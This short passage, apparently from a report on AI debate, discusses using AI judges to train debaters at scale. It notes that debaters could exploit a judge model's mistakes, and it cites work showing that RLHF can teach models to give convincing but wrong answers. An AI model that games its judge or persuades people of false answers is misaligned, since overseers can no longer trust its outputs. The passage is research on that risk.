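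Large-scale training will probably use AI judges. A run like those of Wells and colleagues, with 512 debates in each of 100 steps, needs 51,200 verdicts. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than four years of full-time work, while the whole run cost about $250 with an AI judge. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and using it as the judge. Debaters could exploit any human mistake that such a model copies, as well as the model's own mistakes, which a person reading the same debate might spot at once.

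No published experiment appears to have trained debaters directly on human verdicts. The closest evidence comes from training without an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can teach models to give convincing but wrong answers.
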